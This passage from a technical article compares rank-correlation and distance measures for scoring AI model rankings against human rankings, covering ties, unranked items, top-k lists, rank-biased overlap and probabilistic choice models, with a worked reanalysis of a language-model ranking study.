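**Tau-a** is the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties. In the example, it is the average of 0.67 and 0.33 from the first section, or 0.50. In an example from Urbano and Marrero, the six ways of breaking a three-way tie give taus from 0.20 to 0.60, with an average of 0.40. However, ties lower the highest possible score. Even if the model returned exactly A | B, C | D, tau-a would be only 0.83.

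**Tau-b** divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs the human orders (five here) and the number the model orders (six). *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, gives the same formula but describes its tie terms as numbers of tied values. They have to be numbers of pairs that only one side ties.

**Tie-aware pairwise accuracy**, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed for machine translation, treats a tie as a third possible verdict and measures how often the model's verdict matches the human's. It suits data in which ties reflect real indifference. **Strict preference overlap**, from Karnysheva and colleagues, uses only the pairs that the human strictly orders, so a model loses credit for tying one of those pairs but not for ordering a pair that the human tied.

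The remaining two measures are distances. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give both formulas and credit them to earlier work by Ronald Fagin and colleagues. **K(p)** adds 1 for each reversed pair and p for each pair tied in only one ranking. The **Hausdorff distance** is the largest number of reversed pairs that can remain when one ranking's ties are broken first and the other's are then broken to bring the two rankings as close together as possible. In the example, the human's ranking can become ABCD or ACBD. ACBD is farther from the model's BACD, with two pairs reversed, so the distance is 2.

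*Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that several distances for tied rankings are within constant multiples of each other. For the distances in the table, the larger of Th and Tm is at least half their sum and at most the whole sum, so the Hausdorff distance lies between K(½) and K(1). K(1) is at most twice K(½), but a difference of that size is enough that switching from one distance to another can reverse the order of two models.

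### The price of a one-sided tie

Tau-x is K(½) on another scale. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018) defines it with a grid of scores for each ranking. The entry for "A against B" is 1 if A is above B or tied with it, and −1 if A is below B. To get tau-x, we multiply the matching entries of the two grids, add up the products and divide by the number of entries.

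Each pair of items has two entries, A against B and B against A, so there are 2N entries in all. The two products for a pair add up as follows:

- If both rankings order the pair the same way, the products are 1 and 1, which add up to 2.
- If both tie the pair, they are again 1 and 1, which add up to 2.
- If the rankings order the pair oppositely, they are −1 and −1, which add up to −2.
- If only one ranking ties the pair, they are 1 and −1, which cancel out.

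Dividing the total by 2N gives (C + Thm − D)/N, as in the table. Because the five counts add up to N, we can replace C + Thm with N − D − Th − Tm:

tau-x = (N − 2D − Th − Tm) / N = 1 − 2K(½)/N

The same replacement in the formula for tie-aware accuracy gives:

accuracy = (N − D − Th − Tm) / N = 1 − K(1)/N

Tau-x can be compared directly with accuracy when it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because (1 + tau-x)/2 equals 1 − K(½)/N. The only difference between the two measures is then that a one-sided tie counts as half a reversal in tau-x and a whole reversal in accuracy. In the running example, the rescaled tau-x is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.67. Accuracy is lower because it deducts an extra half point, out of six, for the model having ranked B and C apart.

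K(½) is also known as the Kemeny–Snell distance, after the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. Published values are not always directly comparable because the unit varies. Escobedo and colleagues count a reversal as 1 and a one-sided tie as ½. Plaia, Buscemi and Sciandra (2021), in *Consensus among preference rankings*, count them as 2 and 1, so their distances are twice as large for the same two rankings.

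Gazeel's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, shows that the penalty p for a one-sided tie must lie between ½ and 1 if the measure is to be a true distance and such a tie is to count no more than a reversal. Below ½, the triangle inequality fails, as a later section explains. Tau-x uses the lowest penalty in this range, and tie-aware accuracy uses the highest.

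The penalty for a model that ties a pair the person would have ordered can depend on how the application handles ties. If the application settles each tie by a coin flip, it will make the wrong choice half the time, so a penalty of ½ is natural. If it tells the user that the two drafts are equally good, that statement is false, and a penalty of 1 is easier to defend.

Tau-x and tie-aware accuracy penalize splitting a human tie as much as missing a human preference. In the rain example, the two-level assistant matches six of the user's eight strict preferences and both ties, while the assistant with the full order matches all eight preferences and neither tie. Both measures give both assistants 0.80. Strict preference overlap is 0.75 for the two-level assistant and 1.00 for the full order. Someone who considers one kind of error worse than the other needs strict preference overlap or separate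 penalties for Th and Tm.

The next table compares five possible model outputs with the human's A | B, C | D.

| Model's ranking | Gamma | Tau-a | Tau-b | Tau-x | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B and C level, then D | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A, then B, C and D level | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
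| B, A, C, D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| All four level | undefined | 0.00 | undefined | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The measures disagree about the third and fourth rows. The model in the third row ranks the person's favourite first but ties the rest, while the model in the fourth row orders everything but swaps the top two. The third-row model scores higher on tau-x, the fourth-row model scores higher on overlap, and the two are equal on tie-aware accuracy. Choosing the better model requires deciding which mistake matters more.

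### The dispute over tau-b

Tau-b is a common choice for tied rankings, though some statisticians think it should not be. In 2002 Emond and Mason proposed replacing it with tau-x, a correlation derived from Kemeny's distance, as Hurley (2023) describes in *Studentising Kendall's Tau*.

Emond and Mason's best-known objection to tau-b, which Escobedo and colleagues repeat, is that it gives 0/0 when a ranking with every item tied is compared with itself. Two identical rankings ought to agree perfectly, and tau-x gives 1 in this case. The distance 1 − tau-b can also violate the triangle inequality.

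The 0/0 reflects a disagreement about what ties mean. Tau-b enters a tie as 0, treating it as indifference that adds nothing to the score. Tau-x treats a tie as what Escobedo and colleagues call "a positive statement of agreement", so two people who both rank B and C level agree about that pair. Tau-b therefore discards evidence if the ties are real judgments.

Tau-b becomes 0/0 when a model gives every draft the same mark, which sometimes happens. Suppose tau-b is 0.60 on eight prompts and undefined on two. The average is 0.60 if we drop the undefined cases and 0.48 if we count them as zeros. Urbano and Marrero treat tau-b as undefined when one side ties everything, whereas Gazeel's charts show it as 0. A report that uses tau-b should state how many cases were undefined and how they were handled.

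Tau-b still has a good defence, which starts from a description that Gazeel takes from Vigna (2014), *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*. Each ranking is written as a list of numbers, one per pair of items, with 1 or −1 for the two possible orders and 0 for a tie. Tau-b is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a standard measure of whether they point in the same direction. A ranking that ties every item is a list of zeros, which has no direction. On this view, 0/0 is the correct answer because such a ranking contains no order to agree with.

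Tau-x can also badly misrepresent a disagreement. Gazeel compares A | B, C | D | E with its exact reversal, E | D | B, C | A. Tau-b is −1, but tau-x is only −0.80 because both rankings tie B and C. Gazeel counts this as a shortcoming of tau-x. Larger groups of ties make it much worse. Suppose a person ranks one of ten drafts first and the other nine equal last, while a model ranks the same nine equal first and the person's favourite last. The model reverses all nine strict preferences and matches all 36 tied pairs, so tau-b is −1 but tau-x is +0.60.

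The most useful argument for tau-b is its chance level. Like Kendall's tau without ties, it averages 0 for unrelated rankings, however many ties they contain. Tau-x doesn't, because some ties coincide by luck:

average tau-x for unrelated rankings = (share of pairs the human ties) × (share of pairs the model ties)

Gazeel noticed a small bias of this kind when comparing weak orders drawn at random. Of the 75 weak orders of four items, 13 tie any given pair, so the average tau-x is (13/75)², or 0.03. Gazeel accepted the bias, which shrinks as rankings get longer. But randomly drawn weak orders of many items contain few ties, while ratings on a five-point scale contain many, however many items are rated. If a person and a model each tie half the pairs, the average tau-x is 0.25 even when their rankings are unrelated.

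Tau-b is therefore still the better choice when ties come from indecision or a coarse scale, because a chance level of zero matters more than having a defined score when all items are tied. When ties are real judgments, tau-x or tie-aware accuracy is better, provided its chance level is reported too. Even when ties reflect indecision, tau-b lowers a model's score for ordering items the person left tied. If the person ties one pair among four items and the model returns ABCD, matching every preference the person expressed, its tau-b is only 0.91.

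### An assistant that ranks objects in a car

Karnysheva and colleagues applied two of these measures to language models and got a different winner from each. Their scenario is a voice assistant that has to judge which of the objects known to be in a car matter for a trip. The study covers 23 contexts (destinations and weather conditions) and 40 personal objects. The reference is a single "model user", whose preferences sort the objects into at most four levels per context, with an average of 3.56. The language models were 2023 versions of GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the behaviour of the measures doesn't depend on the models' age.

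For the main comparison, the researchers asked each model about pairs of objects in both presentation orders, and allowed "none" as an answer. Conflicting answers counted as a tie. They then turned the answers into a weak order by one of two rules:

- *Pairwise-Score* gives an object one point for every object it beats and half a point for every tie, then ranks the objects by points. Only objects with exactly equal points end up level.
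- *Pairwise-SCC* looks for loops. It draws an arrow from one object to another if the first is at least as good, and places objects level if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other objects. (SCC stands for "strongly connected components", the mathematical name for such groups.)

Pairwise-Score and Pairwise-SCC can produce different rankings from the same answers. Suppose a model's answers fit the order ABCD, except that its choice between A and D changes with the order in which they are presented and so counts as a tie. Under Pairwise-Score, the drafts get 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 points, and the order is still ABCD. Under Pairwise-SCC, the arrows run from A to B to C to D and, because of the tie, back to A. All four drafts therefore rank equally, even though the model had a clear preference in the other five pairs.

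With 40 objects there are 780 pairs, so there are many chances for such a loop. Pairwise-SCC produced an average of 2.04 levels with GPT-4 and 1.04 with Llama 2. Pairwise-Score produced 24.5 levels with GPT-4, about seven times as many as the user had. A pointwise method, in which the model scores each object separately, produced about four levels.

| Method | Overlap, GPT-4 | Overlap, Gemini | Overlap, Llama 2 | K(½), GPT-4 | K(½), Gemini | K(½), Llama 2 |
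|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 241.5 | 253.5 | 254.1 |
| Pairwise-SCC | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 170.7 | 167.4 | 176.9 |
| Pointwise | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 191.6 | 208.0 | 182.1 |

Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for K(½). With all three models, Pairwise-Score has the best overlap and the worst K(½), while Pairwise-SCC has the worst overlap and the best K(½). The researchers chose the best prompt separately for each measure, so the 0.85 and the 241.5 come from different prompts, but with GPT-4 the number of levels was the same in both.

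The tied-pair counts explain this result. Pairwise-Score ties almost no pairs, so it ranks one item above the other even in most of the pairs that the user ties. Overlap ignores these errors, while K(½) adds a half-point penalty for each. Pairwise-SCC ties nearly all pairs, so it misses most of the user's strict preferences. Overlap treats each miss as a complete failure, but K(½) penalizes it only half as much as a reversal. Neither measure penalizes Pairwise-SCC for tying pairs that the user also ties.

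Two other methods appear only in the overlap results. Using the raw pairwise answers, with no rule to make them consistent, gave overlaps of 0.80 for GPT-4 (in the 21 contexts with valid output), 0.76 for Gemini and 0.21 for Llama 2. Llama 2's overlap was 0.68 under Pairwise-Score, which suggests that its contradictory answers still contained some information about the order. Asking GPT-4 for a complete list gave the highest overlap, 0.94, but it returned a usable list in only 7 of the 23 contexts.

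### Checking the distances against a baseline

K(½) depends on the number of pairs, so a score of 170.7 means little without a reference point. Karnysheva and colleagues give an upper limit of 40², or 1,600, and the average score of a model that inverts the user's preferences, which they put at 568. The upper limit is too high, because 40 objects make only 780 pairs and each pair adds at most 1 to the score.

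The distance of 568 for an inverted ranking doesn't fit the rest of the results. The researchers point out that inverting a tie leaves a tie, so an inverted ranking should add 1 to the distance for each strict preference and nothing for each tie. That would mean 568 strict preferences per context. A model that ranked all 40 objects level would add half a point for each, and so score 284. Llama 2 under Pairwise-SCC came very close to doing this. It averaged 1.04 levels over 23 contexts, which means it ranked everything level in 22 contexts and used two levels in the other. Yet its average distance was 176.9, and a single context can't account for the gap of 107 between that and 284.

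The number of levels is another reason for doubt. With an average of 3.56 levels and never more than four, the user could have at most about 571 strict preferences per context, and only if the levels were almost equal in size in every context. That seems unlikely, because it would require about as many objects to be essential for a rainy walk as irrelevant to it.

The figures fit if the inverted ranking also broke all the user's ties, with a penalty of half a point for each. If S is the number of strict preferences, then S + (780 − S)/2 = 568, which gives S = 356 and leaves 424 tied pairs. A ranking that tied every item would then have a penalty of 178, very close to Llama 2's 176.9. This is a reconstruction from the published averages, but it fits them much better than the paper's description does.

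If it is right, Pairwise-SCC's success mostly disappears. The best distance in the study, Gemini's 167.4, is only 6% lower than the 178 for an assistant that expresses no preferences. On tau-x, Pairwise-SCC with GPT-4 scores 0.56, a ranking that ties every item 0.54, and Pairwise-Score with GPT-4 0.38. Pointwise scoring, whose number of levels was closest to the user's, did worse than the all-tied ranking with every model.

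Even a tie-free list that matched all 356 strict preferences would split 424 ties, for a penalty of 212, which is worse than the all-level ranking's 178. Whenever a person ties more than half the pairs, an all-level ranking scores better than every tie-free list on K(p) for any penalty p above zero, and so on tau-x and tie-aware accuracy too.

Karnysheva and colleagues recommend Pairwise-SCC for applications in which both ties and strict preferences matter. These baselines make that hard to accept, since an assistant that reproduces 14% of the user's strict preferences will usually be unable to say whether an umbrella is more useful in the rain than a laptop. Their recommendation of Pairwise-Score for applications that need only the strict preferences is sounder. Overlap has a baseline of 0.5, because a random tie-free order matches half of the strict preferences on average. GPT-4 is well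 above that at 0.85, and Llama 2 is more modestly above it at 0.68.

A study like this one could avoid the problem by publishing the five counts for each context, along with the scores of a ranking that ties every item and of the best possible ranking without ties. The counts would also let readers apply a different penalty for ties without running the models again.

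## Scoring unranked items and weighting the top places

The human in the running example ranked A | B, C | D and never read draft E, while the model returned B, A, C, E, D. Every score so far has left E out. This is appropriate when the person hasn't read the draft, but people may leave an item unranked for other reasons, and the reason affects the score.

### Three meanings of a gap

A person who was never shown E has no view of it. Escobedo and colleagues mention limited time, lack of expertise and conflicts of interest as common reasons for this. Organisers may also split a long list among several judges, because people become less objective and more frustrated as the number of options grows. Under what they call a neutral treatment, a blank is not evidence of how E compares with any other draft, ranked or unranked.

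An editor who reads all five drafts and lists only the best four has judged the unlisted draft, E, to be worse than every draft listed. Such a list is called a top-k list, where k is the number of items on it.

The person may have read E but **judged it incomparable** with the other drafts, perhaps because E is a poem and the rest are formal letters. This differs from a tie. If E and A were exactly equal, a small improvement to E would put it ahead, but a slightly better poem may still be impossible to compare with a letter. A person can also find E incomparable with some drafts and clearly better than others.

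### Every place draft E could take

If the person had read E, they could have ranked it in any of seven places: first, last, in one of the two gaps between groups, or tied with one of the three groups. The table gives the pair counts against the model's order for each place.

| Where the human puts E | C | D | Th | Tau-x | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (E ignored) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
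| First | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Level with A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Between A and B, C | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Level with B and C | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Between B, C and D | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Level with D | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Last | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With one draft out of five unread, tau-x could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.70. A quicker calculation assumes that the four missing pairs either all disagree with the model's ranking or all agree with it, which gives a range of −0.10 to 0.70. A value of −0.10 is impossible, because the person would have to rank E, the unread draft, above A, B and C but below D, even though they ranked D below all three. The quick range is still safe to report because it always contains the true range.

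Placing E last happens to give the same tau-x as ignoring it. The two treatments give different accuracies, and they would also give different tau-x values for most other model orders.

If the person never saw E, it makes sense to report the score without E and give the range beside it. Averaging over the seven places is less useful. The average here, 0.41, is lower than 0.50 only because it mixes the model's results on the drafts the person read with guesses about a draft they didn't read.

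If the person finds E incomparable with every other item, they have no hidden order for E to guess. The model contradicts nothing the person believes as long as its ranking fits some placement of E in theirs, so the fairest distance is the one to the closest placement. That distance is K(½) = 1.5, the same as when E is ignored. But dividing it by ten pairs instead of six would raise tau-x to 0.70 and credit the model with agreement on four pairs for which the person expressed no preference.

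### Scaled tau-x

Ignoring E sounds simple, but a formula can do it badly. We can fill an unranked item's entries in the tau-x grids with zeros, so that it adds nothing to the total, but ordinary tau-x still divides by the number of entries for the full set of items. Escobedo and colleagues show what goes wrong with a person who ranks two items out of three. Only one of the three pairs has a judgment, so this ranking agrees with itself at only 1/3. (They also give 1/4 for a ranking of three items out of four, but by their own formula it should be 1/2, because three of the six pairs have judgments.)

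In the running example, ordinary tau-x is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.30, and no model could score above 0.60 against this human. Scaled tau-x corrects this by counting only the items that both sides ranked. If there are n items in all and both sides ranked m of them:

scaled tau-x = tau-x × n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1))

In the example, this gives 0.30 × 20/12 = 0.50. Scaled tau-x is therefore the usual (C + Thm − D)/N, where N counts only pairs of shared items. It equals ordinary tau-x when no items are missing, and is the only coefficient that satisfies a set of axioms a later section discusses. If raters judged only some of the pairs of shared items, N should be the number of pairs they judged.

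The drawback is that a score based on very few shared items looks the same as one based on many. With two shared items and no ties, scaled tau-x can only be 1 or −1, so a model that orders them at random gets a perfect score half the time. The chance of a perfect score at random falls to 17% with three shared items and to under 1% with five.

Averaging scores across prompts can hide the problem. Suppose the model's and the human's rankings have two drafts in common on one prompt, where the model scores 1, and ten in common on another, where it scores 0.40. The average is 0.70, but pooling all 46 pairs gives 0.41. The pooled score summarizes the evidence better, although it lets long rankings dominate. Escobedo and colleagues object to this when several people's rankings are being combined, and a later section describes their example with ten judges.

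Two rankings that share fewer than two items have no pair to compare. The distance that matches scaled tau-x, K(½)/N, is defined as zero in this case. This is harmless in the problem it was designed for, finding a complete consensus ranking, because someone who ranked a single item is at distance zero from every candidate and can't affect which one wins. But in an evaluation, a distance of zero means perfect agreement. If three prompts out of ten have no shared pair and the other seven average 0.30, counting the three as zeros lowers the average to 0.21. Those prompts should be left out of the average and counted separately.

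Any score that skips unranked items should come with the overlap between the two rankings, for instance "0.50, based on four of five drafts and six of ten pairs". It also helps to say whether the model or the person left items unranked, because a model that leaves out drafts has failed at part of its task, whereas a person may not have been shown them.

### Top-k lists

With top-k lists, a missing item does carry information, because it ranks below everything on the list. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, work out what this implies for each pair. Suppose a person and a model each choose their top three of five drafts, and the person lists A, B, C while the model lists B, D, E. There are four cases:

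- Both lists contain both drafts. The pair then counts as usual, but these two lists share only B, so there are no such pairs.
- One list contains both drafts and the other contains one of them. The person puts A ahead of B, but the model lists B and omits A, so this is a reversal. B and C, B and D, and B and E are also of this kind, and the two lists agree on all three.
- Each list contains a different one of the two drafts. The person puts A above D and the model puts D above A. There are four of these pairs, and all are reversals.
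- One list contains both drafts and the other contains neither. The person orders A and C, and the model's list doesn't. The pair D and E is the same with the roles switched. Each costs a penalty p.

The distance is 5 + 2p, where p is the penalty. The optimistic penalty of 0 gives a distance of 5, the smallest that any completion of the two lists could have. A penalty of ½ gives 6, the average over all completions.

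Measures based on positions also need a place for the missing drafts. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* describes two conventions. The averaged convention gives every unlisted draft the average of the unfilled places, which here is 4.5. The pessimistic convention puts them all in last place, 5. Fagin and colleagues instead put them just after the end of the list in their experiments, at k + 1, which here is 4. The footrule between the two lists is 10 with the averaged convention, 12 with the pessimistic one and 8 with k + 1.

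Of these values, only 10 can be the footrule between complete rankings that extend the two lists. Fagin and colleagues proved that, when every item is on at least one list, the footrule is the same however we order the missing items. The averaged convention gives that value. Using a fixed place such as k + 1 has a different advantage, which is that it preserves the triangle inequality even when nobody knows the full set of items. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* favours the pessimistic convention because it allows the distances between short ballots to be built up from small changes, such as swapping two neighbours or dropping the last name. The averaged convention is the better default for comparing a model with a person on a known set of drafts.

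The score also depends on which items are counted. Escobedo and colleagues suggest, as a stopgap, that people with top-k lists could tie all unlisted items at place k + 1 and use tau-x. This works badly when the lists are short and there are many items to choose from. Suppose a person and a model each pick three different drafts out of 100, with no overlap. The 94 drafts that both leave out produce 4,371 shared ties, which tau-x counts as agreement, against nine reversals, so tau-x is 0.88. Two random picks would score about the same. If we count only the six drafts that appear on either list, as Fagin and colleagues do, tau-x is −0.60.

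### Rank-biased overlap

Search engines return long lists that share only some of their items, and users mostly look at the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for such lists. At each depth d, we count the items that appear in the top d of both lists and divide by d. This gives the agreement at that depth, A₁, A₂ and so on. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

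RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The persistence p is a number between 0 and 1 that we can think of as the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next. Such a reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is two items if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9. This p is unrelated to the tie penalty, which is also written p.

In a short example, the human ranks the drafts A, B, C, D, with the tie broken, and the model's first four are B, A, C, E.

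| Depth | Drafts in both lists | Agreement | Weight if p = 0.5 | Weight if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.073 |

The four depths contribute 0.42 to the score if p is 0.5 and 0.23 if p is 0.9. The rest of the score depends on the items after fourth place. RBO's minimum is the score if the unseen items never match, and its maximum is the score if they match as soon as possible. The difference between the two is the residual. Most people report an extrapolated value in between, calculated as if agreement stayed at its last observed level.

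| Persistence | Minimum | Extrapolated | Maximum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

With the persistence p at 0.9, almost two thirds of the weight falls beyond the fourth place, so the extrapolated score of 0.72 is mostly a guess. The persistence should be low enough that the lists cover most of the weight.

RBO needs care with preference rankings for two reasons. First, it treats unlisted items as lower than listed ones, which is right if an editor read draft E and left it off the list, but not if the editor never read it. Second, it gives short complete rankings very high scores for how little they agree, because two rankings of the same four drafts must agree fully at depth four and beyond. With p at 0.9, ABCD and its exact reversal DCBA have an RBO of 0.78, and with p at 0.5 they still have 0.21.

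Ties need their own rule, because a group of tied items may straddle the depth at which we are counting. At depth 2, the human in the running example has A and one of B and C, while the model has B and A. Corsi and Urbano worked out three versions in their paper on ties:

- If a tie means equality, both B and C enter at depth 2. The lists then contain three and two drafts and share two, so agreement is 2 × 2/(3 + 2) = 0.80.
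- If a tie hides an unknown order, B and C each count as half present. The total is 1.5 drafts out of 2, or 0.75. This is the average over both ways of breaking the tie, but a ranking with ties scores below 1 against itself.
- A third version corrects for the information lost to the tie, much as tau-b does. It gives 0.87 here, and a ranking always scores 1 against itself.

None of these shows how much the score could change if we knew the hidden order. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. Their example has two lists of six items and a persistence of 0.8. Without ties, the unseen items leave a residual of 0.13. When they tie three items in one list and five in the other, there are 72 ways to break the ties, and the score for the six visible places ranges from 0.34 to 0.71. Collecting longer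 lists reduces the uncertainty from unseen items but not from ties.

### Weighting positions and items

Kendall's tau can also give more weight to the top, and unlike RBO, the weighted version still gives −1 for a complete reversal. Vigna gives each item a weight of 1 divided by its place, so the first four drafts have weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼. The weight of a pair is the sum of its two items' weights. Adding is better than multiplying because a swap between the first and last items of a long list still counts heavily. Vigna computes tau once with each ranking's places and averages the two results. Giving a weight of zero to everything after the first k places turns the weighted tau into a top-k measure.

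The table compares two model orders with a human order of ABCD. One swaps the top two drafts and the other swaps the bottom two.

| Model's order | Tau | Vigna's weighted tau | RBO, p = 0.5 | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | No |
| ABDC | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.96 | Yes |

Vigna developed weighted tau to compare ways of ranking Wikipedia's roughly four million pages by importance. Ranking pages by the number of links to them gave nearly the same top 20 as PageRank, Google's original method. The tau between the two rankings was only 0.75, because almost all of the pairs involve obscure pages in a more or less arbitrary order, but their weighted tau was 0.95. Two other rankings had a tau of 0.92 but a weighted tau of 0.28, because one of them put obscure villages and lists of politicians at the top.

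A ranking of five drafts doesn't have a long tail of noise, so the reason for giving its top places more weight has to come from how someone will use the ranking. Vigna considers a much steeper decline in weight, like the one in RBO, reasonable for very short lists or when only the first few items matter. On long lists, it makes everything below the top irrelevant.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, extend Kendall distance and the footrule in three ways, which can be combined:

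- **Item weights.** Each reversed pair costs the product of its two items' weights. If items a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the model moves a from first to last, the Kendall distance is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5.
- **Position weights.** The user sets a cost for a swap between each pair of neighbouring places. An item's weight is then the average cost per place of its move. If a swap between first and second costs 1 and a swap between second and third costs ½, moving a to the bottom gives the three items weights of 0.75, 1 and 0.5, and the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125.
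- **Similarity.** Each reversed pair is multiplied by how different the two items are, so swapping two near-identical drafts costs almost nothing.

When two neighbouring items swap places, the distance multiplies the same position weight by itself, so halving that weight makes the swap count a quarter as much. Making errors at the bottom count half as much requires a weight of about 0.71 there instead of 1.

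The similarity weights could help with human rankings. If drafts B and C differ only in a comma, a rater forced to order them will do so almost at random, and a small weight keeps that pair from affecting the score much. But someone has to decide how similar the drafts are, and that decision can change which model wins.

When a model acts only on its first choice, such as an assistant that drafts five replies and sends one, the order of the other four affects nobody. Top weighting suits this case, but it is simpler to measure how often the model's first choice is also the person's, counting any of the person's joint favourites as correct. Both weighted measures in the table still give BACD about half marks, although the assistant would send the wrong draft. Also reporting where the person ranked the model's choice shows how bad the error was, since sending the second-best draft is usually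 better than sending the worst.

Skipping unranked items is also risky when the first choice matters. In the running example, a model that returned E, A, B, C, D would have a scaled tau-x of 0.83, but its assistant would send E, the one draft the person never read.

Top weighting is a poor choice when the ranking is used for something other than choosing the best answers. A filter that discards the worst answers depends on accuracy at the bottom of the ranking. If developers train another model on all ten pairs from each ranking, every pair matters, so an unweighted measure is more natural.

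### Partial orders

Someone who finds E better than D but can't compare E with A, B or C has given a partial order, in which preferences are still transitive but some pairs are unranked. A weak order can't represent these preferences, because E would have to tie with both A and B, yet the person prefers A to B.

We can still use pair counts by scoring only the pairs that have an answer. In the running example, E and D add one concordant pair, which makes the score (5 − 1)/7 = 0.57. *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (Tibély, Pollner and Palla, 2016) describes two distances that use completions, which are complete rankings consistent with a partial order. The nearest-neighbour distance uses the two completions, one from each partial order, that are closest to each other. The Hausdorff distance works as it does for ties, with completions in place of the rankings made by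 breaking ties.

The number of completions can grow exponentially with the number of items. Tibély and colleagues report that computing the footrule version becomes NP-complete if either ranking is a general partial order, so no known method is fast on every long list. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) shows that the nearest Kendall distance is NP-hard to compute even between a complete ranking and a partial order, though a fast method can guarantee an answer no more than twice the true distance. This is not a problem for five drafts, which have only 120 possible orders without ties, but for long lists it is a good reason to count the answered pairs.

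For each item, Tibély and colleagues compare the sets of items that the two orders place below it, then correct the result for chance. Their measure needs no completions. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for independent ones, and it is more sensitive to differences near the top.

### When gaps are not random

Leaving out missing pairs gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. This is often false, because researchers choose which pairs to collect. To save money, they often send raters only the close pairs, assuming the answers to the others are obvious.

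Suppose the person's full order is ABCD and raters see only the neighbouring pairs, which are A and B, B and C, and C and D. If the model's order is BACD, it gets two of these three pairs right (67%), but it would get five of all six pairs right (83%). The corresponding taus are 0.33 and 0.67. The lower score comes entirely from the choice of pairs. If raters instead skip pairs that they find difficult, the score is biased upward, because the easy ones remain.

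In this case, transitivity can recover the missing pairs, such as A and C. With real raters, the inferred preferences are only as reliable as the close judgments they are based on, which are the least reliable judgments people make.

A better solution is to include some of the obvious pairs at random and correct for how rarely they were chosen. For example, if a model agrees with people on 60% of 100 close pairs and 95% of 100 far pairs, its overall agreement is 77.5%. If raters see all the close pairs and a random ten of the far ones, the expected agreement on the 110 pairs is only 63%. Counting each far pair ten times restores the expected result to 77.5%. The estimate is noisier than it looks, since ten pairs now carry half the weight. If some kinds of pair had no chance of being chosen, the method can't work and we can only give a range, as we did for draft E.

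A comparison of two models can be biased if only one model's scores were used to choose the pairs. If "close" means that model 1 gave the two drafts similar scores, the sample consists of pairs that model 1 ranks little better than chance. Model 2 may rank many of them correctly, so it could do better on this sample even if the two models are equally good over all pairs. Using both models' scores to choose the pairs, or neither's, avoids this bias.

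## Using probability models of choice

The measures so far treat a human answer as fixed, although the same person might answer differently tomorrow. We can instead assume that human choices are random draws from a probability model. We set the model's parameters using the AI's preferences, then calculate how probable the actual human answers are. This probability is the likelihood of the human data, and a higher likelihood means closer agreement.

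### Three models for three drafts

Suppose an AI's scores for drafts A, B and C translate into strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The **Bradley–Terry model** makes the chance of choosing an item proportional to its strength:

P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B) = 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67

By the same formula, people should choose B over C 67% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same chances. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Reward models, which score answers during AI training, usually output the logarithm of the strength. The difference between two scores then sets the odds, and a difference of 0.69 means odds of two to one.

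The **Plackett–Luce model** extends this to whole rankings by repeated choice. The person picks a first draft from all three in proportion to strength, then picks from the two that remain:

P(A, B, C) = 4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.38

The **Mallows model** needs only an order from the AI. That order is the central ranking, and other rankings become less probable the farther they lie from it. Lebanon and Mao (2008), in *Non-Parametric Modeling of Partially Ranked Data*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

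P(ranking) = q^d / ψ

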